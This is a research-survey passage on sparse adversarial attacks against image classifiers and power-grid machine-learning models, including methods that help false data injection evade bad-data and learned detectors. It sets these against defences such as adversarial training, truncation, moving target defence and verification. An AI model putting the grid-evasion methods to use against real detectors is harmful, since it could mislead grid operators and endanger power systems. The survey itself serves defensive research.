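Researchers build learned detectors mainly to catch false data that pass the residual test because they agree with the network equations. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* summarises in a table what each check usually catches. The last row reflects earlier work in which FGSM and its iterative version could get past the learned detector but not the residual test.

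| Kind of false data | Bad data detection | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Catches it | Catches it |
| Changes that fit the network equations | Misses it | Catches it |
| FGSM changes aimed at the learned detector | Catches it | Can miss it |

The two checks partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An attacker who uses FGSM to fool the learned detector risks making the readings inconsistent, and a change that keeps them consistent may not fool the detector. But Zografopoulos and colleagues report that other attacks have evaded both checks in simulations, though they usually preserved less of the original false data's intended effect as their success rate rose. Moving target defence, which changes the grid or the detector over time, is one response.

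Changing few inputs has no obvious advantage against a learned detector, because the detector may respond to the pattern of a change as well as its size. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that records altered by FGSM in Adult, a standard census dataset, visibly departed from the distribution of the originals, which could expose them as anomalies. Limits on L0, L2 or L∞ do not preserve the relationships between columns.

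A sparse change directly disturbs fewer of the relationships between inputs, but it can disturb each one more. Suppose the temperatures in a building's 16 zones normally rise and fall together. If an attack raises all of them by 0.2 °C, they still move together. If it raises only one by 3.2 °C, the average still rises by 0.2 °C, but that zone no longer matches the other 15. A detector that has learned the pattern could flag this, even though a 3.2 °C change is well within the normal range for a single room. This matters most for inputs such as building temperatures, which never pass through state estimation.

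Not every learned detector detects such patterns. The 2026 work on low-magnitude attacks points out that some learn which readings vary together without enforcing the physical laws behind the variation. It also proves that scaling each reading separately, a routine step before training, can distort the geometry that separates consistent readings from inconsistent ones. A detector may therefore miss a change because of how its designers prepared the data, regardless of how many inputs were altered.

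If the detector is itself the model under attack, a low alarm rate shows only that the attack worked. If it guards another model, such as a load forecaster, the attack may never have used the detector's gradient, so success against the forecaster is little evidence of whether the detector will respond. FGSM transferred poorly between the event classifiers of 2025, so an attack that fools one detector may well fail against another. Results may also differ between grids, so evaluations on several test beds, such as *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), are relevant to judging defences.

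To test directly whether changing fewer inputs helps an attack avoid detection, researchers would tune L0-FGSM and FGSM to do equal damage to the same model. They would then count the alarms each attack triggers in bad data detection and in an independent learned detector, using the alarms triggered by clean readings as a baseline. Neither the voltage stability study nor the two studies of bad data detection made this comparison.

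## Iterative and exact searches compared with one gradient step, 2019 to 2026

When L0-FGSM fails to change a model's output, either the model is robust or the attack changed the wrong inputs. A stronger search can help determine which. Since 2019, researchers have built many such searches for image classifiers, and a few have searched for weaknesses in grid models.

### Why one ranking can miss the best inputs

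Suppose the loss is 10x₁x₂ + x₃ + 0.5x₄, all four inputs start at 0, and the attacker may change two of them by 0.5 each. The slopes of inputs 1 and 2 are 10x₂ and 10x₁, which are both zero at the start, while the slopes of inputs 3 and 4 are 1 and 0.5. L0-FGSM therefore raises inputs 3 and 4, which increases the loss by 0.75. Raising inputs 1 and 2 would have increased it by 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

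Plain FGSM also misses inputs 1 and 2, because their slopes are zero and the sign of zero is zero. MG, the greedy attack of 2017, recomputes the gradient after each change, but raising input 3 leaves the slopes of inputs 1 and 2 at zero. A random starting point helps. If inputs 1 and 2 both start at 0.2, for example, each has a slope of 2, twice that of input 3.

Whether L0-FGSM picks the better pair of inputs also depends on the step size, ε. At an ε of 0.1, inputs 1 and 2 gain 0.1 and inputs 3 and 4 gain 0.15. L0-FGSM picks the better pair here, but it picks the worse one when ε is above 0.15. Sparse attacks usually need larger steps than dense ones, which makes this mistake more likely.

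A general bound shows the same effect for a single input. If the loss has slope g with respect to that input, and the slope changes by at most λ per unit of movement, the actual gain from a step of size ε differs from the predicted ε|g| by at most λε²/2. With a slope of 2 and a λ of 10, a step of 0.1 has a predicted gain of 0.2 and an error of at most 0.05. A step of 0.5 has a predicted gain of 1 and an error of up to 1.25, so it could lower the loss.

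*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) proves a version of this bound for attacks that may set a pixel to any value, and measures how well slopes predict the actual effect of such changes. On nine networks that classify small colour photographs, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five networks for larger photographs, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. On two of these larger-photograph networks, changing a pixel ranked in the top 0.1% was predicted to reduce the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but increased it by 0.02 to 0.05.

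L0-FGSM would pick pixels of this kind. However, the measurements were taken partway through a search and used the largest changes the pixel scale allows, so the ranking should be more reliable for a small ε at the true input. The signs of the gradient, which are all that FGSM needs, were also more reliable than the ranking. On the nine smaller networks, they gave the best of a pixel's eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

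Since there are usually too many sets of inputs to try, the iterative attacks below look for a good one without testing them all.

### Sparse-PGD: separate searches for place and size

*Sparse-PGD* describes an attack that writes the perturbation as the product of a set of magnitudes and a binary mask. The magnitudes give the change each pixel would undergo if selected, and the mask is 1 for selected pixels and 0 for the rest. Because gradient steps cannot move the mask smoothly between 0 and 1, the attack gives each pixel a continuous score and selects the k pixels with the highest scores.

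1. Start with random magnitudes and random scores.
2. Select the k pixels with the highest scores and apply their magnitudes to the image.
3. Compute the gradient at the altered image. Move the magnitudes a small step in the direction of its sign, as FGSM does, and keep every pixel within its valid range.
4. Raise the scores of pixels whose magnitudes would increase the loss and lower the scores of the others.
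5. Repeat until the model's answer changes or the rounds run out. If the selection stays the same for three rounds in a row, draw new random scores.

In the four-input example, suppose the attack has selected inputs 1 and 3 and all magnitudes are 0.3. Input 2 now has a slope of 3, while input 3 has a slope of 1. Input 2 can replace input 3 in the selection because its score rises faster.

The attack has two versions. One updates only the magnitudes of the selected pixels, which refines the current selection. The other also updates the magnitudes of unselected pixels, which prepares alternatives to that selection.

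The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs, with k = 20 of the 1,024 pixels. It gives the percentage of images that four variants of the ResNet-18 network still classified correctly. SparseFool approximates the boundary between classes with a flat surface. PGD0, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, takes repeated gradient steps and cuts the changes back to k pixels after each one. SAIF also separates magnitudes from a mask but updates them differently. Sparse-RS swaps pixels at random and keeps a swap only if it helps the attack, so it needs no gradient.

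| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained against L∞ attacks | Trained against L2 attacks | Trained against sparse attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 84.5% |
| SparseFool | 17.5% | 54.5% | 55.0% | 81.2% |
| PGD0 | 0.4% | 21.4% | 17.2% | 78.0% |
| SAIF | 3.2% | 42.7% | 48.0% | 76.6% |
| Sparse-PGD (better version) | 0.0% | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 0.0% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 36.2% |

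Sparse-PGD did better than the other gradient attacks on all three networks with special training. The L2-trained network kept 17.2% accuracy under PGD0, about three times its accuracy under Sparse-PGD, so testing with PGD0 alone would have overstated its robustness.

The last column shows that any gradient attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Against the network trained to resist sparse attacks, Sparse-PGD left 75.3% of images correctly classified, but random search left only 36.2%. This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give little useful guidance even though harmful changes exist. L0-FGSM is exposed to the same problem because it also relies on gradients, and it takes only one step.

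Sparse-PGD let each selected pixel take any value, so these results do not apply to a small ε. A separate test also capped the size of each change, as L0-FGSM does. The attack altered a circular patch of 208 pixels in larger photographs and targeted an ordinary network with 83.0% accuracy on clean images. The better version of the attack reduced accuracy to 47.2% with a cap of about 3% of the pixel range, and to 9.0% with a cap of 25%.

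The search also takes much more computation than one gradient step. The benchmark allowed up to 10,000 rounds, and on one of the hardest networks each version took more than 40 minutes to process 1,000 images on a data-centre graphics card.

### σ-zero: a smooth substitute for the count

Sparse-PGD fixes k and tries to fool the model within that limit. σ-zero, the attack of Cinà and colleagues, looks for the smallest k that is enough. The count itself has no useful slope, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an input moves at all. σ-zero replaces it with

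δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ),

where σ is a small constant, set to 0.001. An unchanged input adds 0 to this sum. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996, almost a full count, while a change of 0.03 adds 0.47. The sum therefore falls smoothly as changes shrink, which gives the attack a slope to follow.

Each round takes a gradient step that lowers both the margin of the correct class and the approximate count divided by the number of inputs. The attack then resets to zero every change below a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises to remove more changes if the model misclassifies the altered image, and falls to keep more if it does not. Without the reset, the attack left tiny changes on nearly all of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

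Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with attacks that can change at most k individual colour values, with three values per pixel. The table gives success rates on two CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Trained against dense attacks, k = 24 | Same network, k = 50 | Trained against L1 attacks, k = 24 | Same network, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 38.2% | 59.7% | 23.0% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-RS | 72.5% | 86.6% | 30.9% | 45.7% |
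| Sparse-PGD (better version) | 66.4% | 91.1% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| σ-zero | 77.1% | 95.3% | 38.7% | 73.0% |

They report that σ-zero did better in 17 of 18 such comparisons. On one robust network for large photographs, it needed to change a median of three values out of about 150,000, compared with nine for an earlier fast attack. Images the network already misclassifies count as successes with zero changes, which lowers both medians.

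The ranking differs in the 2026 paper on gradient proposals. On standard CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero and PGD0 failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as an ensemble that runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS. Cinà and colleagues counted colour values and gave each attack about 2,000 passes through the network. The later test instead counted whole pixels and compared σ-zero with the three attacks combined, which had far more computing time.

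How to count changes to grid data depends on the model. A voltage waveform sample is a single value, as in the σ-zero tests, while a measurement unit that reports several quantities is more like a pixel with three colour values.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also tests an attack that combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to propose pixel swaps, but keeps a swap only if checking the model's actual loss shows an improvement. In 17 of 18 settings, a single run beat the ensemble or came within one percentage point of it. Accepting every proposed swap raised the attack's failure rate by 9 to 29 percentage points.

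The search method can affect the number of changes as much as the model does. In *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025), three solvers attacked the same network on the same 100 handwritten digits and changed about 11, 17 and 29 pixels on average. *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph on which its method made 4 changes and an earlier one made 425, though a single image may not be typical. An attack that succeeds with 11 changes shows that 11 are enough, but fewer might also work.

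### Sparse steps from an L1 limit

A limit on the total size of the changes can also produce a sparse step. If the absolute changes may add up to at most B, the gain in the linear approximation is at most B times the steepest slope. The attacker reaches that maximum by changing only the input with the steepest slope, by B. This is the same step as L0-FGSM with k = 1 and ε = B.

Frank-Wolfe methods repeat this calculation. Each round finds the best perturbation for the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it, adding at most one new input to the current perturbation. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tested these methods on a CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% accuracy and a B of about 0.25.

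| Attack | Values changed on average | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe, 1 round | 1 | 92.88% |
| Frank-Wolfe, 10 rounds | 2.78 | 92.08% |
| Projected gradient steps under the same L1 limit, 10 rounds | 2,957 | 94.19% |

Concentrating the budget worked better than spreading it over nearly every value, but neither attack lowered accuracy much. Ten rounds lowered it by 2.3 points and one round by 1.5, so with such a small budget the first step caused most of the drop. FGSM reduced accuracy to 20.9% in the same study, but it could change every value by 0.25, which allows a total change more than 3,000 times as large.

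An L1 limit does not guarantee sparsity, as the 2,957 changed values show. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that, on most networks, a Frank-Wolfe method changed fewer inputs than a projected method with almost the same limit, so the sparsity came partly from the optimiser.

### Deleting readings from an attack detector

In *@PAD*, Ozdagli, Barreto and Koutsoukos (2020) used an integer program to attack a small neural network that labels power grid disturbances as normal events or cyberattacks. The network takes 128 inputs, 116 from four phasor measurement units and 12 from control panel logs. The attacker knows the network and uses the integer program to choose up to K inputs to delete, so that the network receives them as zeros and labels an attack as normal.

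The network has five hidden neurons, each of which passes on its signal if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. This gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the network is linear within each one. Choosing which inputs to delete then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A standard solver can solve it exactly. Ozdagli and colleagues tried the combinations one at a time and stopped at the first that produced the wrong label.

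The test data contained 774 attack events and 220 normal ones. The last two counts in the table follow from the reported accuracy because the normal events were not modified.

| Inputs deleted (K) | Accuracy | Attack events still detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.23% | 708 |
| 1 | 31.08% | 202 |
| 3 | 16.29% | 55 |
| 6 | 12.77% | 20 |

Deleting a single input made the network miss 506 of the 708 attack events it had detected. This is a severe failure, but the network was already weak. It recognised fewer than half of the normal events, and labelling every event an attack would have given 77.9% accuracy.

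The deletions also changed inputs far more than L0-FGSM would with a small ε, because a voltage reading that drops to zero moves by its full value. A ranking for deletions should therefore multiply each input's slope by its distance from zero, much as Grad0 multiplies slope by available room. Ozdagli and colleagues did not compare their search with a gradient ranking, so the study does not show how much the exact method gained.

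The paper does not check whether the remaining readings were consistent with those set to zero. A simple rule would flag a live line with normal current and zero voltage, regardless of the classifier's output. The paper also treats each input as a separate sensor, although each measurement unit supplies 29 inputs.

This approach works only for small networks, because every extra neuron doubles the number of combinations. A layer of 100 neurons would have about 10³⁰ combinations. Stopping at the first successful attack saves time when one exists, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every combination.

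### Voltage errors in a power flow model

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, tested a much larger neural network, with about 7.5 million parameters, on a 14-bus grid. The network predicts the solution of the AC power flow equations, which determine the voltages and power flows for given generation and loads.

Parker searched for inputs for which the network predicts a safe voltage but the actual voltage is too low. For a chosen load bus, the network had to predict a voltage of at least 0.94 of nominal, the lower limit, while the power flow solution gave 0.90 or less. Starting from an operating point in the training data, an optimiser computed the smallest change to the inputs that met both conditions. Parker ran this search for nine load buses from ten starting points each, for a total of 90 runs.

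The optimiser found a solution in 64 cases. The voltage errors were 0.04 to 0.06, but the conditions require an error of at least 0.04, so the lower end of that range does not indicate the network's usual accuracy. Most solutions changed two inputs or fewer. In one, setting the voltage at a single generator bus to 0.97, a change of 0.04, was enough, while another took six changes.

Parker minimised the L1 size of the change and counted the altered inputs afterwards. The small counts are therefore a by-product of an L1 objective, as in the Frank-Wolfe attacks, and a search that minimised the count might change even fewer inputs. Because loads were fixed, only eight inputs were available, the power and voltage at four generator buses. (Some printed solutions also change the voltage at the reference bus, which Parker describes as fixed.) An attack that changes two inputs therefore changes a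 quarter of those available, so it is less sparse than the count alone suggests.

The inputs were physically valid in a way the other attacks' inputs were not. Every input stayed within its operating limits, and the optimiser solved the full AC equations for each altered point, so the network's answer was compared with the correct answer for the same inputs. Without any falsified readings, the network was wrong about operating conditions that could occur, though an operator would want to avoid them.

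This difference matters when L0-FGSM is used to test a power flow model, because the usual attack keeps the correct answer y fixed while it changes the inputs, and in power flow the correct answer changes with the inputs. If a generator's voltage falls by 0.05, a nearby load voltage may also fall by 0.05, and a perfect model would predict that fall. Measured against the old answer, the perfect model would appear to have an error of 0.05. A valid test has to follow the slope of the difference between the network's prediction and the true solution, as Parker's optimiser did.

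Many of the solutions had generator voltages close to their lower limits, and Parker suggests adding more such points to the training data. A separate search for the largest possible errors found voltage errors of up to 0.08. The optimiser only looks for local solutions, so neither search was guaranteed to find the worst case, and the lack of a solution in 26 cases is not evidence that the network was safe in those cases.

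### What a failed attack leaves untested

If L0-FGSM changes a classifier's label, anyone can confirm the error by running the model on the altered input. The result is conclusive for that input, k and ε, whatever a better search finds, provided that the altered data are plausible and the correct answer has not changed. It does not show how often the model would fail on other inputs.

A failed L0-FGSM attack does little to rule out other sparse attacks. With k = 5 on a 784-pixel image, it tests only one of about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels, and only one direction and size of change for each pixel in that set. Defenders who use one-step attacks in training face the same weakness.

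Proving that no sparse attack exists requires covering every set of pixels an attacker could change. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) explains how to do this without checking each set separately. If a verifier proves that no change to a particular group of 50 pixels alters the model's answer, it has also covered the 2.1 million sets of five within that group. With enough overlapping groups, it can cover every set of five pixels in the image.

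*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) also calculates a linear lower bound on the margin that holds for every permitted change, then subtracts the k largest reductions that individual pixels could cause. If the result is still positive, no attack on k pixels can succeed. Otherwise, the method divides the problem into smaller parts and tries again. The subtraction resembles Grad0's ranking, but it uses a guaranteed bound instead of the local slope. For changes to five pixels, the method verified 87.2% of candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The best earlier method verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively. These were small image classifiers, and larger networks are harder to verify.

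Some grid models have so few inputs that a tester could simply try every pair. The building load forecasts of Chao and colleagues use 288 weather values, which form 41,328 pairs. Each value in a pair can be raised or lowered by ε, so testing all four combinations for every pair would take 165,312 runs of the forecaster. This would show whether L0-FGSM had found the most harmful pair, although smaller changes to the same inputs could do more damage if the model is strongly nonlinear.

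The same approach would not work for the event classifier with 257,760 readings per record, because those readings form about 33 billion pairs. For a model of that size, a tester can combine repeated gradient steps with a random search that ignores the gradient. The random search is worth running because it can expose weaknesses that gradient masking hides, as it did for the image network trained against sparse attacks.

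## Defences against sparse changes and how they were tested

The image network whose weaknesses random search exposed was a product of adversarial training, the most common defence against gradient attacks. In each round of training, an attack alters the training inputs, and the model adjusts its parameters to give the right answers anyway. With θ for the parameters, the goal is to

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ), y),

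where the maximum covers every permitted perturbation δ. The attack only approximates that maximum, so the model learns to resist the changes that this particular attack finds. In most published work the permitted changes are small shifts to every input, which is an L∞ limit.

### The gap that L∞ training leaves

A model that withstands every change within an L∞ limit of ε also withstands L0-FGSM at the same ε, because changing each of k inputs by at most ε stays within that limit. This guarantee does not cover larger steps, which a sparse attack usually needs to do as much damage as a dense one.

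Two linear classifiers each have 100 inputs. Model A has a weight of 1 on ten inputs and 0 on the rest, and model B has a weight of 0.1 on all 100. The table shows how far each attack can shift their scores.

| Attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 inputs, by 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 inputs, by 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 10 inputs, by 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

With a margin of 1, both models withstand the first two attacks, but only model B withstands the third. L∞ training gives no advantage to either model, because the worst L∞ shift depends only on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 10 for both. Penalising that sum also tends to set many weights to zero, so L∞ training may make a linear model more like model A.

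*Sparse-PGD* shows that the gap can be wide for image networks. The last column gives the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs when an ensemble of gradient and random searches can set 20 pixels to any colour.

| Training | Clean images | 20 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ changes (four networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Against L2 changes (four networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
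| Against L1 changes (two networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Against PGD0, an earlier sparse attack (two networks) | 77.5%, 90.0% | 2.4%, 4.5% |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Against Sparse-PGD, with the TRADES loss | 89.8% | 61.7% |

The L∞ networks were trained on changes of about 3% of the pixel range, while the sparse attacks could change a pixel by about 32 times as much. The networks trained against PGD0 did worse than the L∞ networks, even though they were trained on sparse changes. They kept 56% and 61% accuracy against PGD0 itself, so their training protected them against that attack but against little else.

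Two choices helped the networks trained against Sparse-PGD. The attack changed more pixels in training than in the test (120 instead of 20), and it took 20 steps each time. The TRADES loss gave the best result. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images when changing the image changes the network's output.

For a grid model that only has to resist L0-FGSM with a small ε, ordinary L∞ training at that ε may be enough. However, it also trains the model against many changes that a sparse attack cannot make, which may reduce clean accuracy unnecessarily.

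### Training on one-step sparse attacks

Running 20 attack steps in every round of training is slow. When Zhong and colleagues used one step instead, accuracy against the ensemble fell from 36.2% to zero with the plain loss, and from 61.7% to 31.0% with TRADES.

The plain network showed catastrophic overfitting, meaning it resisted only the attack it had trained on. It classified 90.4% of images correctly after the one-step attack, but only 77.5% of clean images. Presumably it had learned to infer the correct label from the altered pixels, since the attack uses that label to choose which pixels to alter.

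Zhong and colleagues then tested whether the one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels or the wrong size of change. When they scaled its changes down in stages from full size to zero, accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so resizing the changes would not have made the attack strong. The changes that did fool the network were to quite different pixels. Under an L∞ limit, by contrast, this kind of overfitting comes from changes of the wrong size, and remedies designed for that case did not solve the problem here.

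A second difficulty is that, during training, a slight adjustment to the network's parameters can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful one, which makes the gradient that guides training jump. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on this jump that grows with the distance between the old worst change and the new one. Two permitted changes can be at most 3.5 apart in straight-line distance under the usual L∞ limit for these photographs, but up to 27 apart when 120 pixels can take any colour.

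The study smooths the loss in two ways. Soft labels replace a target such as "100% cat" with something like "90% cat, 6% dog, 4% fox", based on the network's own earlier predictions. A trade-off loss mixes clean and attacked images,

(1 − α) × loss on the clean image + α × loss on the attacked image,

with α between 0 and 1. A small α makes training smoother but gives less weight to robustness.

| One-step training | Accuracy, 20 pixels changed |
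|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0% |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6% |
| Soft labels | 29.3% |
| Both | 30.3% |
| TRADES loss, soft labels and random noise | 63.0% |

Soft labels accounted for most of the improvement. The last version took 50 minutes to train and classified 82.5% of clean images correctly. Training with 20 steps and the same additions reached 65.5% accuracy under attack and 82.2% on clean images, but took almost five and a half hours. On larger photographs, with 200 pixels changed, one-step training reached 72.4% in 44 hours, and 20-step training reached 77.8% in 360 hours.

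These tests are demanding because the gradient attacks had full access to the finished network. However, they do not show how the method would work on grid data, where readings cannot take arbitrary values and there may be far fewer inputs.

### Limiting the influence of any one input

Adversarial training does not change the model's structure. A designer can instead change how the model combines its inputs, so that a few of them cannot dominate the result.

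Suppose five meters measure the same flow and read 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 MW. The mean and median are both 100. If an attacker raises the lowest reading to 198, the mean rises to 120 but the median only to 101. If the false reading is 1,098 instead, the mean is 300 and the median is still 101. Replacing the two lowest readings with very high ones would move the median to 102. With three false readings, the attacker can set the median to any value.

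Truncation applies this idea to a model's score. A linear score adds up the terms tᵢ = wᵢxᵢ, one for each input. The truncated version sorts the terms, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. Changing k inputs can shift each position in the sorted list by at most k places. If the clean terms in ascending order are t₁ to tₙ, the truncated sum under attack must therefore lie between

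t₁ + … + tₙ₋₂ₖ and t₂ₖ₊₁ + … + tₙ,

however large the changes are. For the five meters with k = 1, the upper limit is 100 + 101 + 102 = 303, or an average of 101. In a neural network, a designer can truncate the sums in the first layer, before a false value spreads to the others.

Truncation also discards useful information. Suppose a score has weights (4, −3, 2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and all six inputs equal 1. Truncation with k = 1 drops the terms 4 and −3, the two that matter most. With k = 2, only 0.5 and −0.5 remain, and they cancel out. Truncation suits models with many overlapping inputs, such as several meters on one line or hundreds of samples of a waveform, but it suits a load forecaster poorly if a few weather values carry most of the information.

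Truncation also protects against large changes more than small ones. If the attacker can change one of the five readings by only 1 MW, raising the middle one from 100 to 101 MW moves the median by 1 MW but the mean by only 0.2 MW. L0-FGSM with a small ε makes small changes to a few inputs, so truncation could make the model slightly easier to mislead.

### Household consumption detectors

The closest work to training against sparse changes on power data involves a single input. *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, by Madabhushi and Dewri, studies detectors of abnormal household electricity use. A neural network forecasts the next minute's consumption from the previous 60 readings. The detector divides the forecast's error by the average error so far and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

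These detectors can miss a long surge because the forecaster adapts to it. When consumption stays 12 kW too high for three hours, the forecasts soon rise by a similar amount, the error shrinks and the alarm stops.

To prevent this, Madabhushi and Dewri altered 5% of the training examples. In each, they changed only the latest of the 60 readings, by a random amount between 4 and 13 kW, and kept the true next value as the target. They used the gradient's sign to choose the direction, but reversed FGSM's rule so that the step lowered the loss. Because they always changed the same input, the training did not involve ranking the inputs.

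The test attacks changed between 5% and 100% of the readings in a year of data, adding between 1 and 100 kW to each. The table shows averages over all 2,000 combinations. The feedforward network is the simplest of the three models. The iterative method applies FGSM repeatedly in smaller steps.

| Forecaster | Training | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Ordinary | 55.3% | 48.4% |
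| Feedforward | FGSM | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 51.4% | 44.1% |
| LSTM | FGSM | 95.1% | 12.2% |
| LSTM | Iterative | 45.2% | 18.7% |
| CNN-LSTM | Ordinary | 96.4% | 5.9% |
| CNN-LSTM | FGSM | 96.1% | 5.3% |

Adversarial training helped the simplest network most and hardly changed the CNN-LSTM, which had never followed the surges closely. Training on stronger attacks did not always help. The LSTM trained with the iterative method detected fewer attacks than the ordinary LSTM. For the feedforward network, random additions to the last reading worked about as well as gradient-based ones, so its improvement came mostly from training on sudden jumps.

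At one reading per minute, a false alarm rate of 5% still means about 72 alarms a day. The rate may be higher on days without an attack. Madabhushi and Dewri set the threshold for this network at the 80th percentile of its scores on validation data, so about a fifth of those scores exceed it. During an attack, large errors raise the average in the score's denominator, which lowers the scores of normal readings.

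The simulated attacker did not know the detector or the defence and used no gradients. The attack represents appliances drawing extra power, so the readings reflect real consumption, although 100 kW is an implausible load for one house. The FGSM-trained feedforward network detected 98.6% of attacks when the power was added all at once, but only 79.6% when it rose gradually. An attacker who could compute gradients on the retrained model might evade detection even more often, but the experiments did not include one.

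### Moving target defence

Moving target defence relies on making the attacker's knowledge out of date. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* describes two versions and tests them on simulated networks of 14, 30 and 118 buses.

One version replaces a single learned detector with ten that vote. The operator makes ten copies of a base detector, adds random noise of up to 10% to their weights, and retrains each copy on false data of a different size. Some copies also go through adversarial training. Because the ten copies have different decision boundaries, a change that evades one may not evade the others. The operator renews the whole group at intervals.

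The other version changes the grid itself, using devices on some transmission lines to adjust the lines' reactance. In the DC model, the power flow on a line equals the difference in voltage angle across it divided by its reactance. Suppose an attacker wants the operator to believe that the angle difference across a line has grown by 0.02, and the last reactance the attacker knew was 0.10. The attacker would then raise the flow reading by 0.20, or 20 MW if one unit is 100 MW. If the reactance is now 0.11, the reading should rise by only 18 MW, so the false reading no longer agrees with the readings from other lines.

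The table gives the results for the 14-bus network. Detection means the share of adversarial false data that raised an alarm.

| Defence | Detection | Preparation time | Extra generating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors, six of them adversarially trained | 94.2% | 64 minutes | None |
| Large reactance change, residual test only | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Large reactance change, one retrained detector | Over 99% | 19 seconds | 1.6% |
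| Small reactance change, ten detectors, one adversarially trained | Over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

With the small reactance change alone, the residual test caught only 9% of the attacks. The combined defence was right more than 99% of the time on normal readings and ordinary false data.

The perturbations in these tests were much more realistic than plain FGSM. The attack searched for the smallest change that would fool the detector and kept it consistent with the network equations, so that it would pass bad data detection. It could alter at most half of the parts of the estimated state that the original false data had already altered. This sparsity limit applies to the state, and one altered voltage angle can still affect several meter readings.

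The attacker did not know the defence, however. The researchers computed the attacks on the old base detector and, where the reactances changed, with the old network equations. Four fixed defences, including adversarial training with FGSM, detected none of the attacks when attackers could recompute their changes for the defended model. The gap between 0% and 99% therefore reflects both how good the defences were and how much each attacker knew.

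The method is meant to deny the attacker up-to-date knowledge, so testing it against an outdated attack is reasonable. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that changing the reactances every few hours is often enough. But the high detection rates hold only if the attacker has not learned the new configuration, and the experiments do not measure how quickly the defence weakens when part of it leaks.

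### Adversarial training and smoothing on several testbeds

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* tests detection of attacks that ignore grid physics and attacks that obey it. The main detector is a random forest of 300 decision trees that vote on which of six labels to assign to each half-second of data. It uses 34 features, 22 from physical measurements and 12 from network traffic. The researchers score it by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class and averages those scores, with 1 being perfect.

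The attacks could move each feature by up to 0.10 of its standard deviation. This is an L∞ limit, which doesn't restrict how many features can change, so the tests covered dense attacks. The detector scored 0.96 on clean data, and the table shows its scores under attack with and without adversarial training.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, physical features | 0.79 | 0.93 |
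| Repeated gradient steps on a surrogate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive search that queries the detector | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive search, traffic features as well | 0.34 | 0.55 |

The gradient attack did no better than random search. It had to use a neural network's gradient, as L0-FGSM would against any model built from decision trees. Without the adaptive searches, the undefended detector would have looked considerably more robust than it is.

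Randomized smoothing, the other defence, adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. It scored 0.80 under the adaptive attack, slightly below adversarial training, and raised false alarms on 9.1% of normal half-second windows.

Smoothing can also guarantee that small changes will not alter the answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the guarantee covers any change with an L2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.10 and p = 0.99, this radius is 0.23. L0-FGSM with an ε of 0.10 has an L2 size of 0.10√k when it changes k features, so the guarantee would cover changes to up to five features. It would not cover FGSM on all 34 features, which has an L2 size of 0.58. At a fixed ε, smoothing therefore protects against sparse changes more readily than dense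 ones. The paper reports measured scores but no such guarantee for the detector as a whole.

The adaptive attacker could query the detector, but the researchers do not say whether they recomputed the attacks after adding each defence. If they reused the earlier altered inputs, the scores for the defended detectors are too favourable. The clean score of 0.96 is also optimistic, because it comes from shuffled data, where nearly identical neighbouring windows can end up in both the training and test sets. When the researchers trained on earlier data and tested on later data, the average score fell to 0.88 without any attack.

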